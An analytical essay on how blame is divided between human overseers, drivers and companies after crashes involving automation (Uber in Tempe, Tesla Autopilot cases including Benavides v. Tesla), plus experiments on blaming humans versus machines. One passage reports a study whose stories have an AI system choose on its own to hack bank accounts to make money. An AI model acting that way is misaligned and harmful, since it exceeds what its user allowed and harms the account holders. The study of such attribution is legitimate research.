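Uber's managers had months to think about their decisions, and they knew more than Vasquez did. They removed the second operator, left the Volvo's emergency braking off and barely checked whether operators were watching the road. Vasquez's lawyers claimed that Uber had told operators the Volvo's braking was always on. If that is true, she didn't know how much depended on her. Uber also told the NTSB that, in a simulation, software it had ready by September 2018 detected Herzberg in time and prevented the crash. An attentive operator, the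 Volvo's braking or better software would each probably have been enough to save Herzberg, and Vasquez controlled only the first of these.

She therefore partly fits the definition of a moral crumple zone. No one else faced a criminal charge, although federal investigators had found that Uber's decisions contributed to the crash. But she had more control than the term suggests, because she could have stopped the car, and she was at fault for not watching the road. Her sentence of three years' probation was not severe for conduct that contributed to a death, but prosecutors can be criticized more strongly for never explaining why Uber's conduct was not a crime.

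Uber faced consequences outside the criminal courts. It reached settlements with Herzberg's relatives, one in the low millions of dollars, according to Herzberg's daughter. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and the company later sold its self-driving division. But these consequences fell on the company, and some employees told Wired they were surprised that no leaders had lost their jobs. Vasquez lost her job along with the rest of the Tempe staff. She says a fast-food restaurant where she later applied told her to try again once her legal problems had settled down.

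### Kevin Aziz Riad

Riad, who drove for a limousine service, was at the wheel of a Tesla Model S on 29 December 2019. The car had Autopilot on when it left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light on a local street and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda. A Tesla engineer testified that no one had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

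Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge for causing a fatal crash while using a partially automated driving system. He pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to no contest on both counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. A no-contest plea lets a court convict a defendant who doesn't admit guilt.

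The driver of a Tesla Model S in a fatal California crash faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation (Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*), 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. That December, the court ordered him to pay about $23,000 in restitution, Fortune (2023) reports.

Riad is a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than Vasquez because he was supervising a Level 2 system and the danger was easy to see. Vasquez would have had a few seconds to spot a pedestrian at night, but anyone watching the road in Riad's car would have noticed that the freeway had ended and the car was still doing 74 mph. He didn't need to understand the software to know that he should brake.

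Tesla controlled where drivers could use Autopilot and how strictly the car checked that they were paying attention. In the same week as the restitution order, it recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix a defective driver-monitoring system. The recall came four years after the crash and doesn't prove that better monitoring would have made Riad brake, but it supports the view that Tesla had done its own part badly. Prosecutors did not charge the company over the crash, although a civil jury has since held Tesla partly responsible for a different crash.

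Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that the spouse of one victim blamed both Riad and Tesla. She had hoped Riad would go to prison and thought probation was too lenient.

### What a few prosecutions can show

A later case involved Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise. In September 2024, Pennsylvania authorities charged the driver in the Philadelphia crash with homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence. The charge rests mainly on her drinking, so prosecutors don't have to show how well a sober person could have supervised the car.

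Prosecutors tend to choose cases with strong evidence of misconduct, such as phone use, alcohol or a car running a red light at 74 mph. These cases are weak evidence of how the law would treat an overseer who was watching the road and still missed a failure, as drivers did on Volvo's test track. Vasquez and Riad also resolved their cases with pleas, so no jury decided how much responsibility belonged to Uber or Tesla.

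A few cases also can't show how often drivers are blamed. By August 2023, US safety regulators were investigating at least 35 crashes involving Tesla's partially automated systems, with 17 deaths since 2016, according to Claims Journal. Yet Riad's felony case, filed in late 2021, was apparently the first of its kind. This suggests prosecution was rare in those years, though some of the dead were the Tesla drivers themselves, who could not be prosecuted.

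To find out whether automation makes prosecutors harsher or more lenient, researchers would have to compare these drivers with people who killed someone while similarly distracted in ordinary cars. They would also need to count the cases that prosecutors declined. The Tempe case shows that a state can clear the company before federal investigators have finished examining what it did, and later convict the overseer.

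## When do courts make the carmaker share the blame?

On 1 August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a death caused by a driver who was reaching for his phone. Benavides v. Tesla was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury put most of the fault on the driver, George McGee, but Tesla has to pay about $243 million unless it wins its appeal.

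### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he was on Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road with few lights. The car's cruise control limited its speed to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to pick it up.

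The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. McGee drove straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

McGee accepted responsibility from the start. He told the 911 operator "I wasn't looking" and later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial.

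The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

### The case against the design

The plaintiffs didn't dispute that McGee had been careless. They argued that Tesla's design and marketing encouraged this kind of carelessness and that the company could have done more to prevent it.

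The plaintiffs first complained about where Autopilot worked. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the part that keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like Card Sound Road. The plaintiffs wanted *geofencing*, software that blocks a feature outside approved areas. The car could evidently tell the two kinds of road apart already, since it limited the cruise control's speed on one of them.

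They also complained about how the car monitored its driver. It checked for hands on the steering wheel, and if a driver ignored repeated warnings, it gave him a "strikeout" and locked him out of Autopilot. He could cancel the lockout by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on his last trip, and when he crashed, one more chime would have given him another. Tesla recorded this misuse but didn't significantly restrict his access. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, said that the longer suspensions Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall would "probably" have kept him from using Autopilot that day.

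The third complaint was that the collision warning and emergency brakes should have reacted to the Tahoe.

The evidence about marketing was striking but only weakly connected to McGee. In a video released before he bought the car, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. But nothing showed that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims, and he didn't think Musk had influenced his purchase. Cummings conceded that she had no study showing the name "Autopilot" confused people. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* adds that the court criticised the plaintiffs for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

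McGee's testimony helped both sides. He said he knew the car was not self-driving and that looking out for stop signs was his job. He also said he had expected the car to stop for a parked car. A person can believe both things, as most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track seem to have done.

### Tesla's case against the driver

After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn it, calling the crash "entirely the doing of a driver who was reckless in the extreme". Its strongest fact was that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. About a minute before the crash, the car had shown him a message that the cruise control would not brake. His hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds, so a system that checks for hands would not have detected a problem. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also disabled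 the emergency brakes.

Tesla also relied on a Florida rule that juries must judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. It said more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, had geofencing. Tesla considered the CT6's hands-free system a different kind of product. Only four cars used a camera to watch the driver. No car's emergency braking was designed to respond to anything except the rear of a vehicle in its own lane, and Tesla warned that braking for objects elsewhere would cause false alarms and possibly rear-end collisions. It said the car had detected the Tahoe only through "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

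This is a good answer to the complaint about braking. According to Tesla, the plaintiffs never tried to prove that any car on sale in 2019 would have stopped. Alan Moore, their other main expert, acknowledged before trial that he had never conclusively said the emergency brakes should have triggered.

It is a weaker answer to the complaint about strikeouts. Tesla could have imposed a longer lockout through a stricter rule for drivers whose misuse it had already recorded, without adding a sensor. McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds, as the plaintiffs accepted, but Tesla had been able to see for three months that its warnings were not changing his behaviour.

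Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to prove, because people also drop phones in ordinary cars, and some run the same stop sign. Cummings accepted that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and both experts accepted that blocking it would not have stopped him from speeding. The jury had to infer that he would have watched the road if the car had not been steering itself. That seems plausible, since Volvo drivers in the month-long field study became more distracted when using partial automation, but nobody can know what McGee would have done.

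Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Midpage, 2025) and left the jury to decide only the claims about design and warnings.

### A third of the fault and three-quarters of the money

The jury found that McGee's negligence and a defect in the car had both caused the harm, and it assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the loss to Benavides Leon's family at $59 million and Angulo's own loss at $70 million. Tesla owes 33% of the $129 million total, or $42.57 million.

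McGee's share is $86.43 million. Tesla doesn't have to cover it, and the public doesn't know how much of it the plaintiffs received because the terms of his settlement are confidential.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. Compensatory damages pay for the victims' losses, so a jury can divide them according to each party's share of the fault. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so Tesla's 33% share of the fault didn't reduce them. Hanson Bridgett explains that the jurors needed clear and convincing evidence that Tesla had committed intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In setting the amount, they were to consider what Tesla knew about the danger, how serious its misconduct was and how much money it had. The punitive award was about 0.02% of Tesla's value at the time, which was about $1 trillion.

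Tesla therefore owes 33% of the compensation but about 74% of the $329 million the jury awarded in total. The jury held McGee about twice as responsible as Tesla, although someone who saw only the headline figure might think the carmaker got most of the blame.

Tesla could have paid much less. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and that Tesla refused.

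### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858).

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which business groups filed in support of Tesla, argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 wouldn't have expected geofencing, camera monitoring or braking for hazards outside the lane. It also argues that companies will stop adding safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

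That worry is reasonable, but the argument depends on the assumption that Autopilot as Tesla sold it made driving safer. The plaintiffs argued that a system that steers well but monitors its driver badly can create a new danger. They could point to US safety regulators, who later concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use". Tesla replies that the regulators reached this view five years after the crash.

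The plaintiffs also cited the NTSB, which had investigated a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016. The board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. Tesla didn't respond to the report and contends that the regulators rejected these recommendations. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, told Insurance Journal that Tesla had put Autopilot on American roads "before it was ready and before it was safe".

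The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In Tesla v. Banner (2025), a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal 2019 Autopilot crash, in which a Model 3 drove under a trailer. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group, quotes the Banner court as saying that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards. It argues that a company that follows industry standards and tries to reduce misuse hasn't shown the near-criminal disregard for life that Florida law requires. It adds that the jury put most of the fault on McGee. The plaintiffs' best reply is probably McGee's record of strikeouts, because it shows Tesla had information about this driver's misuse.

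Even if punitive damages are allowed, Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the court multiplies the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla wants the court to multiply only its own share of $42.57 million, which would limit the punitive award to $127.71 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support that reading, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla and the Washington Legal Foundation also argue that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share.

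The table shows what Tesla would pay in each case if the compensatory award stays the same.

| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| The whole verdict stands | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages cut to one times Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | Nothing |

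The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. If the court removes only the punitive damages, the finding that Tesla shared responsibility for the crash will stand.

### Why Tesla had won or settled before

Tesla had successfully blamed the driver in earlier cases, and won two trials in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu had survived when her car hit a kerb in Los Angeles. Tesla pointed out that she had used Autopilot on city streets although the manual warned against it. McGee had also ignored a warning about where to use Autopilot, but the plaintiffs in his case used that fact against Tesla by asking why the car had let him use it there.

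The second trial was the first over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver, Micah Lee, had been drinking before his Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on at all, and the jury found no manufacturing defect. In Benavides, both sides accepted that Autopilot was at least partly engaged, and the plaintiffs attacked a design that was the same in every car, so they didn't have to prove that something had gone wrong with McGee's. Two of Lee's passengers were among the plaintiffs in his case, so having an innocent victim isn't enough to win.

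Other cases never reached a jury. Walter Huang died when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier while a game was running on his phone. Tesla settled with his family just before the trial for an undisclosed sum. A settlement like this compensates the family, but no court decides how much of the fault was Tesla's, and the public account is still that Huang was playing a game.

What Tesla owes also depends on whether the victim was the driver or a bystander. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the person who died was the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that under the comparative-fault rules in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. If McGee had died in the crash, his family had sued, and a jury had divided the fault in the same way, Tesla would have owed them nothing in most states, even though the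 jury had found its design partly responsible. In the actual case, the victim was a bystander, so blaming McGee only reduced Tesla's share of the compensation by two-thirds.

This gives a carmaker a strong reason to argue about the driver's conduct when the driver sues. It only has to persuade the jury that he was mostly at fault, which is easy if he was on his phone. The driver, or his family, then bears the whole loss, including the part a jury would attribute to the design. That is close to a moral crumple zone, and the rule can produce it even when the jury understands that the carmaker was also at fault.

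### Getting the data out of the car

After a serious crash, a Tesla normally packs its Autopilot data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023, but Tesla said it had never received the full snapshot from McGee's car. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the snapshot and discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, so the company had had it all along.

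The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file and trying to destroy it. Bloom wasn't persuaded that Tesla had acted deliberately. She called its failure negligent and ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for their related legal and expert costs. (Electrek says that the trial judge later found "willful" violations in this case, but CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit* (2025) shows that a state judge made that finding in a different one, about a Model 3 that hit two trees. Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of test documents in that case more than 20 months after the court had ordered it to produce them.)

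The experts used the snapshot to reconstruct in a video what the car had detected. Without such data, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to show that the car had detected the Tahoe and given no warning. They would still have had McGee's confession, which implicated only him.

The dispute over the data may also have affected the verdict in a less legitimate way. Tesla argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers inflamed the jury by using the dispute to suggest a cover-up, although Bloom had found no bad faith. If Tesla is right, part of the award punished the company for how it handled the evidence rather than how it designed the car.

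The plaintiffs also depended heavily on two expert witnesses, Moore and Cummings, and Tesla argues in its motion that the case fails as a matter of law without their testimony. It made sense for lawyers to spend years on a case with losses that a jury valued at $129 million. Someone with a broken arm would struggle to find a lawyer willing to do the same, and would probably have to claim only against the driver. McGee admitted fault on a 911 recording shortly after the crash, but it took the plaintiffs more than five years to obtain the full record of what his car had detected.

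## Do people blame the human more than the machine?

The Miami jury blamed McGee twice as much as Tesla, but one verdict can't show whether people generally judge this way. Psychologists have mostly tested the question by having participants read *vignettes*, short stories about an accident, and rate who was to blame. When a driver and an automated car both make a mistake, people tend to blame the driver more, though the gap ranges from about 17 points on a 100-point scale to less than three. When only the machine makes a mistake, they blame the machine, often more harshly than they would blame a person for the same mistake.

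### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

The best-known experiments appear in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Awad, Levine and six colleagues. In most of the scenarios, a car kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who must watch and correct any error, and a human or a machine can fill either role. With Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the machine drives and a human watches, whereas Toyota's Guardian watches a human driver and can override them in an emergency.

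In a *missed intervention*, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100 and, in the first three experiments, also how much each had caused the death. The table shows how many more points the human received than the machine.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
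| Four types of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| Human and machine sharing control | 382 | 17.5 |
| Dilemma between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Story in the form of a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The researchers ran the first two experiments in 2017, before the Uber crash in Tempe, so publicity about that case can't explain the result.

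One comparison comes especially close to Elish's idea that the human protects the machine. When a fully automated car hit the pedestrian, participants gave the car or its maker 75.6 points of blame. They gave it only 59.5 when the machine drove the same way but a human supervisor also failed to stop it.

The national sample gives much weaker support for the idea that people blame the human more. Those participants gave the human about 68.5 points of blame and the machine about 66. The newspaper format had produced a gap of 10.7 points in a smaller sample, so the format alone can't explain why the gap was smaller here. The human received more blame in 33 of the 40 demographic groups, but participants overall blamed both heavily.

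People also blamed the human more than the machine when she was the main driver and the machine was supervising her. The overseer's duty to catch errors therefore can't be the whole explanation.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* reports a similar asymmetry between a human driver and an AI assistant. After a crash, participants held the driver much more responsible than an active assistant, by 68 points (1.19 standard deviations). The scale was wider than 100 points, so the 68-point difference isn't comparable with the figures in the table. When there was no crash, participants held the two about equally responsible for the safe trip.

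### Do people make allowances for what the driver could do?

A moral crumple zone exists only if people both put extra blame on the human and overlook how little she could do. An online experiment with 250 people tested this with a story about a partially automated car that drove well for a long time and then suddenly prompted its driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. Each participant read one of five versions. In one, the driver was attentive. In the other four, she was distracted for either a few seconds or minutes, by either the car's entertainment system or her own wandering mind.

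Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones, and they thought that less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. But their ratings of a driver's ability to avoid the crash had no detectable effect on how responsible they held her. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, whether the driver had chosen the distraction or her mind had drifted. They held the car and its manufacturer far less responsible than the driver, and no more responsible when she was less able to act.

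This is the most direct evidence for Elish's claim, but it has weaknesses. Only 50 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and it did not compare an able driver with an unable one. The car had also signaled that it needed help, so participants could reasonably think it had worked as it should. Participants explained their ratings by saying that the driver had chosen to use the car and should have supervised it, and some cited the manual. In effect, they blamed her for taking on a job that people do badly, though the story did not mention that people do it badly.

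People sometimes assign responsibility to someone who had no control. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 people, including participants from China and South Korea. They compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. In each case the vehicle injured a pedestrian and the person inside could not have prevented it. Participants held the people in the driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. Participants expected people who used a driverless car to foresee what might happen, although they didn't think these people had more control than the ordinary taxi passenger.

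People therefore seem to judge the earlier decision to rely on a machine as well as what happened in the last few seconds. That gives some reason to blame someone who bought a partially automated car, but much less reason to blame an employee whose company assigned her to supervise one.

### When only the machine makes a mistake

Other experiments seem to show the opposite bias. Liu and Du asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in partially automated cars. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for a crash the automation caused than they blamed a human driver for an equivalent crash. They also thought the victim of the crash caused by the automation should receive more compensation. The researchers suggest that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger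 negative feelings.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, studied driving without shared control. In two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, people read about the same mistakes made by either a human or a machine driving alone. They blamed the machine more, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations (calculated from the reported statistics).

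The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more. In the second experiment, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 for mistakes in complex ones. People evidently can make allowances for a hard task, but the participants who judged the distracted drivers may not have seen supervising a car as hard, since nothing in the story looked difficult until the car signaled that it needed help.

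Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no bias toward blaming either the human or the machine. They gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Participants put more blame on whichever one had violated a norm. In the last of the three experiments, more blame for one meant less for the other.

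These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers asked people to compare different things.

| What participants judged | Study | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|
| One crash, human and machine both make a mistake | Awad and Levine | The human |
| One crash, only the human or only the machine makes a mistake | Awad and Levine | Whichever made it |
| Two similar crashes, one caused by automation and one by a human | Liu and Du | The automation and its maker |
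| The same mistake by a lone human or a lone machine | Franklin and colleagues | The machine |
| Harm involving a human and a machine that act independently | Meier and colleagues | Whichever violated a norm |

Someone could condemn a driverless car more than a human driver for running a red light and crashing, and still blame a driver more than her car when both fail to notice the light. These judgments are compatible because the first compares two crashes, while the second divides the blame for one.

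Awad and Levine's data also show that blame depends heavily on who made the mistake. In some of their stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the two experiments without a dilemma, making the mistake added about 58 to 64 points of blame, while being human rather than a machine added only two or three. The bias against humans therefore mainly affects how people divide blame when both the human and the machine have failed.

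The meaning of the scores also depends on whom the researchers let participants blame. A low score for "the car" might mean that participants thought the manufacturer did nothing wrong, or only that they thought blaming a car makes no sense. In the experiment with 250 people, they rated the car and its manufacturer separately and gave them similar scores, so the low score for the car wasn't just a refusal to blame an object. Awad and Levine combined the ratings for car and company, which hides any difference between them.

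### How the machine's autonomy changes the result

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much autonomy an AI system had in stories where it hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated the user's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
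|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked it to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user less and the AI more when the AI chose the harmful method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the human 94 points for this choice and gave 74 to an AI that did the same. So people may blame an autonomous AI more than its user but still judge it less harshly than a human in its place.

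Participants also blamed the user less when the story included more possible culprits. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests reduced the user's blame but left the AI's about the same. When the story described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions, the user's blame score fell from 50 to 28 in the version where the AI chose to hack. An accident report that names only "the operator" and "the system" may therefore leave the operator with more blame than one that names everyone who contributed. However, the people in these stories gave the AI instructions and weren't there to check its work, so the results may not apply to overseers.

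In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to an overseer's job. In four experiments, 1,801 people were given a story about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. In the story, an internal investigation found that the team had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants weren't told which member was responsible. They divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee).

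Participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when her teammate was an AI, a difference of 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. The effect appeared for both a minor filing error and serious misconduct. It also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually try to avoid blame.

People didn't always blame the human more than the machine. In the first experiment, participants took 41% of the responsibility when they worked with a colleague and 48% when they worked with an AI, which is still less than half. In the other three experiments, the employee's average share with an AI was between 56% and 66%. Opinions also varied more about the AI teams. In the second experiment, the spread of answers was roughly twice as wide for these teams as for teams of two humans.

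Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect partly to people seeing the AI as less free to decide. In their second experiment, this perception statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. They measured it after participants had assigned responsibility, so some participants may have described the AI as less free in order to justify their answer. The researchers also didn't preregister the experiments, and participants couldn't use the slider to blame the software's developer or the managers who had put the AI on the team.

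### What happens to blame that the AI can't bear?

In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors had to reassign any fault they had given to an AI system. The researchers call it *blame leakage* when that fault goes to the victim or the user instead of the AI's deployer.

Three of the jurors gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript and then revised them in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
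|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

*Absolute leakage* is the total number of points a juror adds to the victim's and user's shares. It is based on the assumption that the deployer should take over the AI's entire 15%, much as an employer answers for an employee. Juror A shifted all 15 points to the deployer, so the leakage was zero. Juror B added 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user, for a leakage of 8. Juror C added 15 to the victim and 10 to the user, for a leakage of 25.

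*Proportional leakage* assumes instead that removing the AI should leave the other three parties' shares in the same ratio. Dividing each of their first shares by 0.85 gives the victim 11.8%, the deployer 47.1% and the user 41.2%. Juror B's answer matches these figures after rounding, so this measure shows no leakage. Juror C still gave the victim and the user about 17 points too many.

Leakage occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%) on the absolute measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) on the proportional one, which can't be calculated for the two answers that had given the AI all the fault. The gap arises because the two measures make different assumptions about who should take on the AI's fault, so a larger sample wouldn't narrow it.

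Both totals include leakage to the victim, which has little to do with moral crumple zones. Blame leaked to the user in 48 of 97 answers (49%) on the absolute measure and in 16 of 95 (17%) on the proportional one. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors shifted blame toward the user, because the absolute measure also counts people who scaled up everyone's share. Even 17% may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without new information, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

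### Can vignettes predict verdicts?

Awad and Levine's team expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when a driver and a car both fail, which would leave companies with too little reason to improve their designs. They acknowledge that people may respond differently to real events, but note that studies finding large differences mostly examine how people would act themselves rather than how they judge others.

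Real jurors also hear testimony, receive legal instructions and have to agree with one another. The plaintiffs' experts in Miami could show jurors what McGee's car had detected and how often he had misused Autopilot, whereas participants in a vignette study may read only that the car failed to swerve. Jurors might blame the driver less after hearing evidence about the car's design, or more after watching a video of him looking at his phone.

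Ratings don't translate into percentages of fault. If a jury divided fault in the same ratio as the scores from the national sample, the driver would get 51% and the car 49%. The Miami jury assigned 67% to the driver and 33% to the car, but McGee had been speeding and reaching for his phone, so the difference doesn't show that real juries are harsher on drivers.

Franklin and colleagues argue that small differences in blame could grow outside the laboratory, because journalists may share the public's bias and people tend to adopt the majority view around them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Franklin and colleagues' results would imply growing hostility to the machine, while Awad and Levine's would imply growing hostility to the driver.

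In work cited by Nguyen and colleagues, Hans found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. That could offset a tendency to blame the nearest human.

Nguyen and colleagues made their experiment more like a trial by teaching participants the legal tests for fault and having them assign percentages. They also told some participants about rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change what the victim received if it crossed a threshold. Only 10 of 258 answers from this group crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from the group that wasn't told about the rules. Real juries may respond more strongly. In an observational study that the paper cites, Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on a victim in states where doing so would leave the victim with nothing.

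Vignettes therefore predict the direction of people's first reactions reasonably well, but they predict poorly how a jury will divide fault. First reactions can still harm an overseer, because an employer may dismiss her or a newspaper may name her long before any jury hears about the system's design.

### When is the human blamed too much?

People are sometimes right to blame a human more than a machine. The user who told an AI to hack bank accounts deserved more blame than the AI. Researchers can't show from blame ratings alone that people blame an overseer *too much*. They also need a standard for how much blame she deserves.

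Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split of blame as the correct answer when nothing in the story identifies the culprit. This is debatable because the story doesn't say whether the employee could question or overrule the AI, so participants had to guess. If she could, it might be fair to hold her more than half responsible. If the bank required her to accept the AI's recommendations, she might deserve almost none of the blame.

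The experiment with 250 people comes closer to showing excessive blame. Participants recognised that some drivers were less able to prevent the crash, yet they didn't hold those drivers less responsible. This conflicts with Porter and colleagues' standard, under which responsibility depends on whether a person could practically have done otherwise. One could defend the participants' view by arguing that the driver was at fault earlier, when she decided to rely on the car. This argument is stronger for the driver who used the entertainment system than for the one whose mind wandered.

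Overseers may also blame themselves too readily. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Depending on the group, an AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with only one option felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

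Having a second option was thus enough to make people feel responsible for a crash that neither option would have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering overseers "pseudo-choices" that give them no real influence. The finding also lends some support to Elish's suggestion that people who believe they are at fault may never assert their rights.

A better test of excessive blame would keep the overseer's lapse the same and vary who made it likely. In one version, she stays up late before her shift, and in the other, her employer schedules her for twelve hours without a break. If people blamed her equally in both, they would be ignoring the employer's part in her failure, which is the mistake Elish describes.

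## Does accountability make people check the machine more carefully?

Blaming overseers too readily might be justified, despite some unfairness, if the prospect of blame made them check the machine more carefully. *Accountability* means expecting to have to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it, and liability is its legal form. Psychologists have tested milder forms on people who use automated aids. These reduced errors in two experiments with students but made no significant difference to professional pilots or to people choosing between job applicants.

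### Students who had to answer for their performance

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than those who were not. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that both omission and commission errors fell. Skitka's team had earlier told students to verify every directive, but that reduced neither kind of error.

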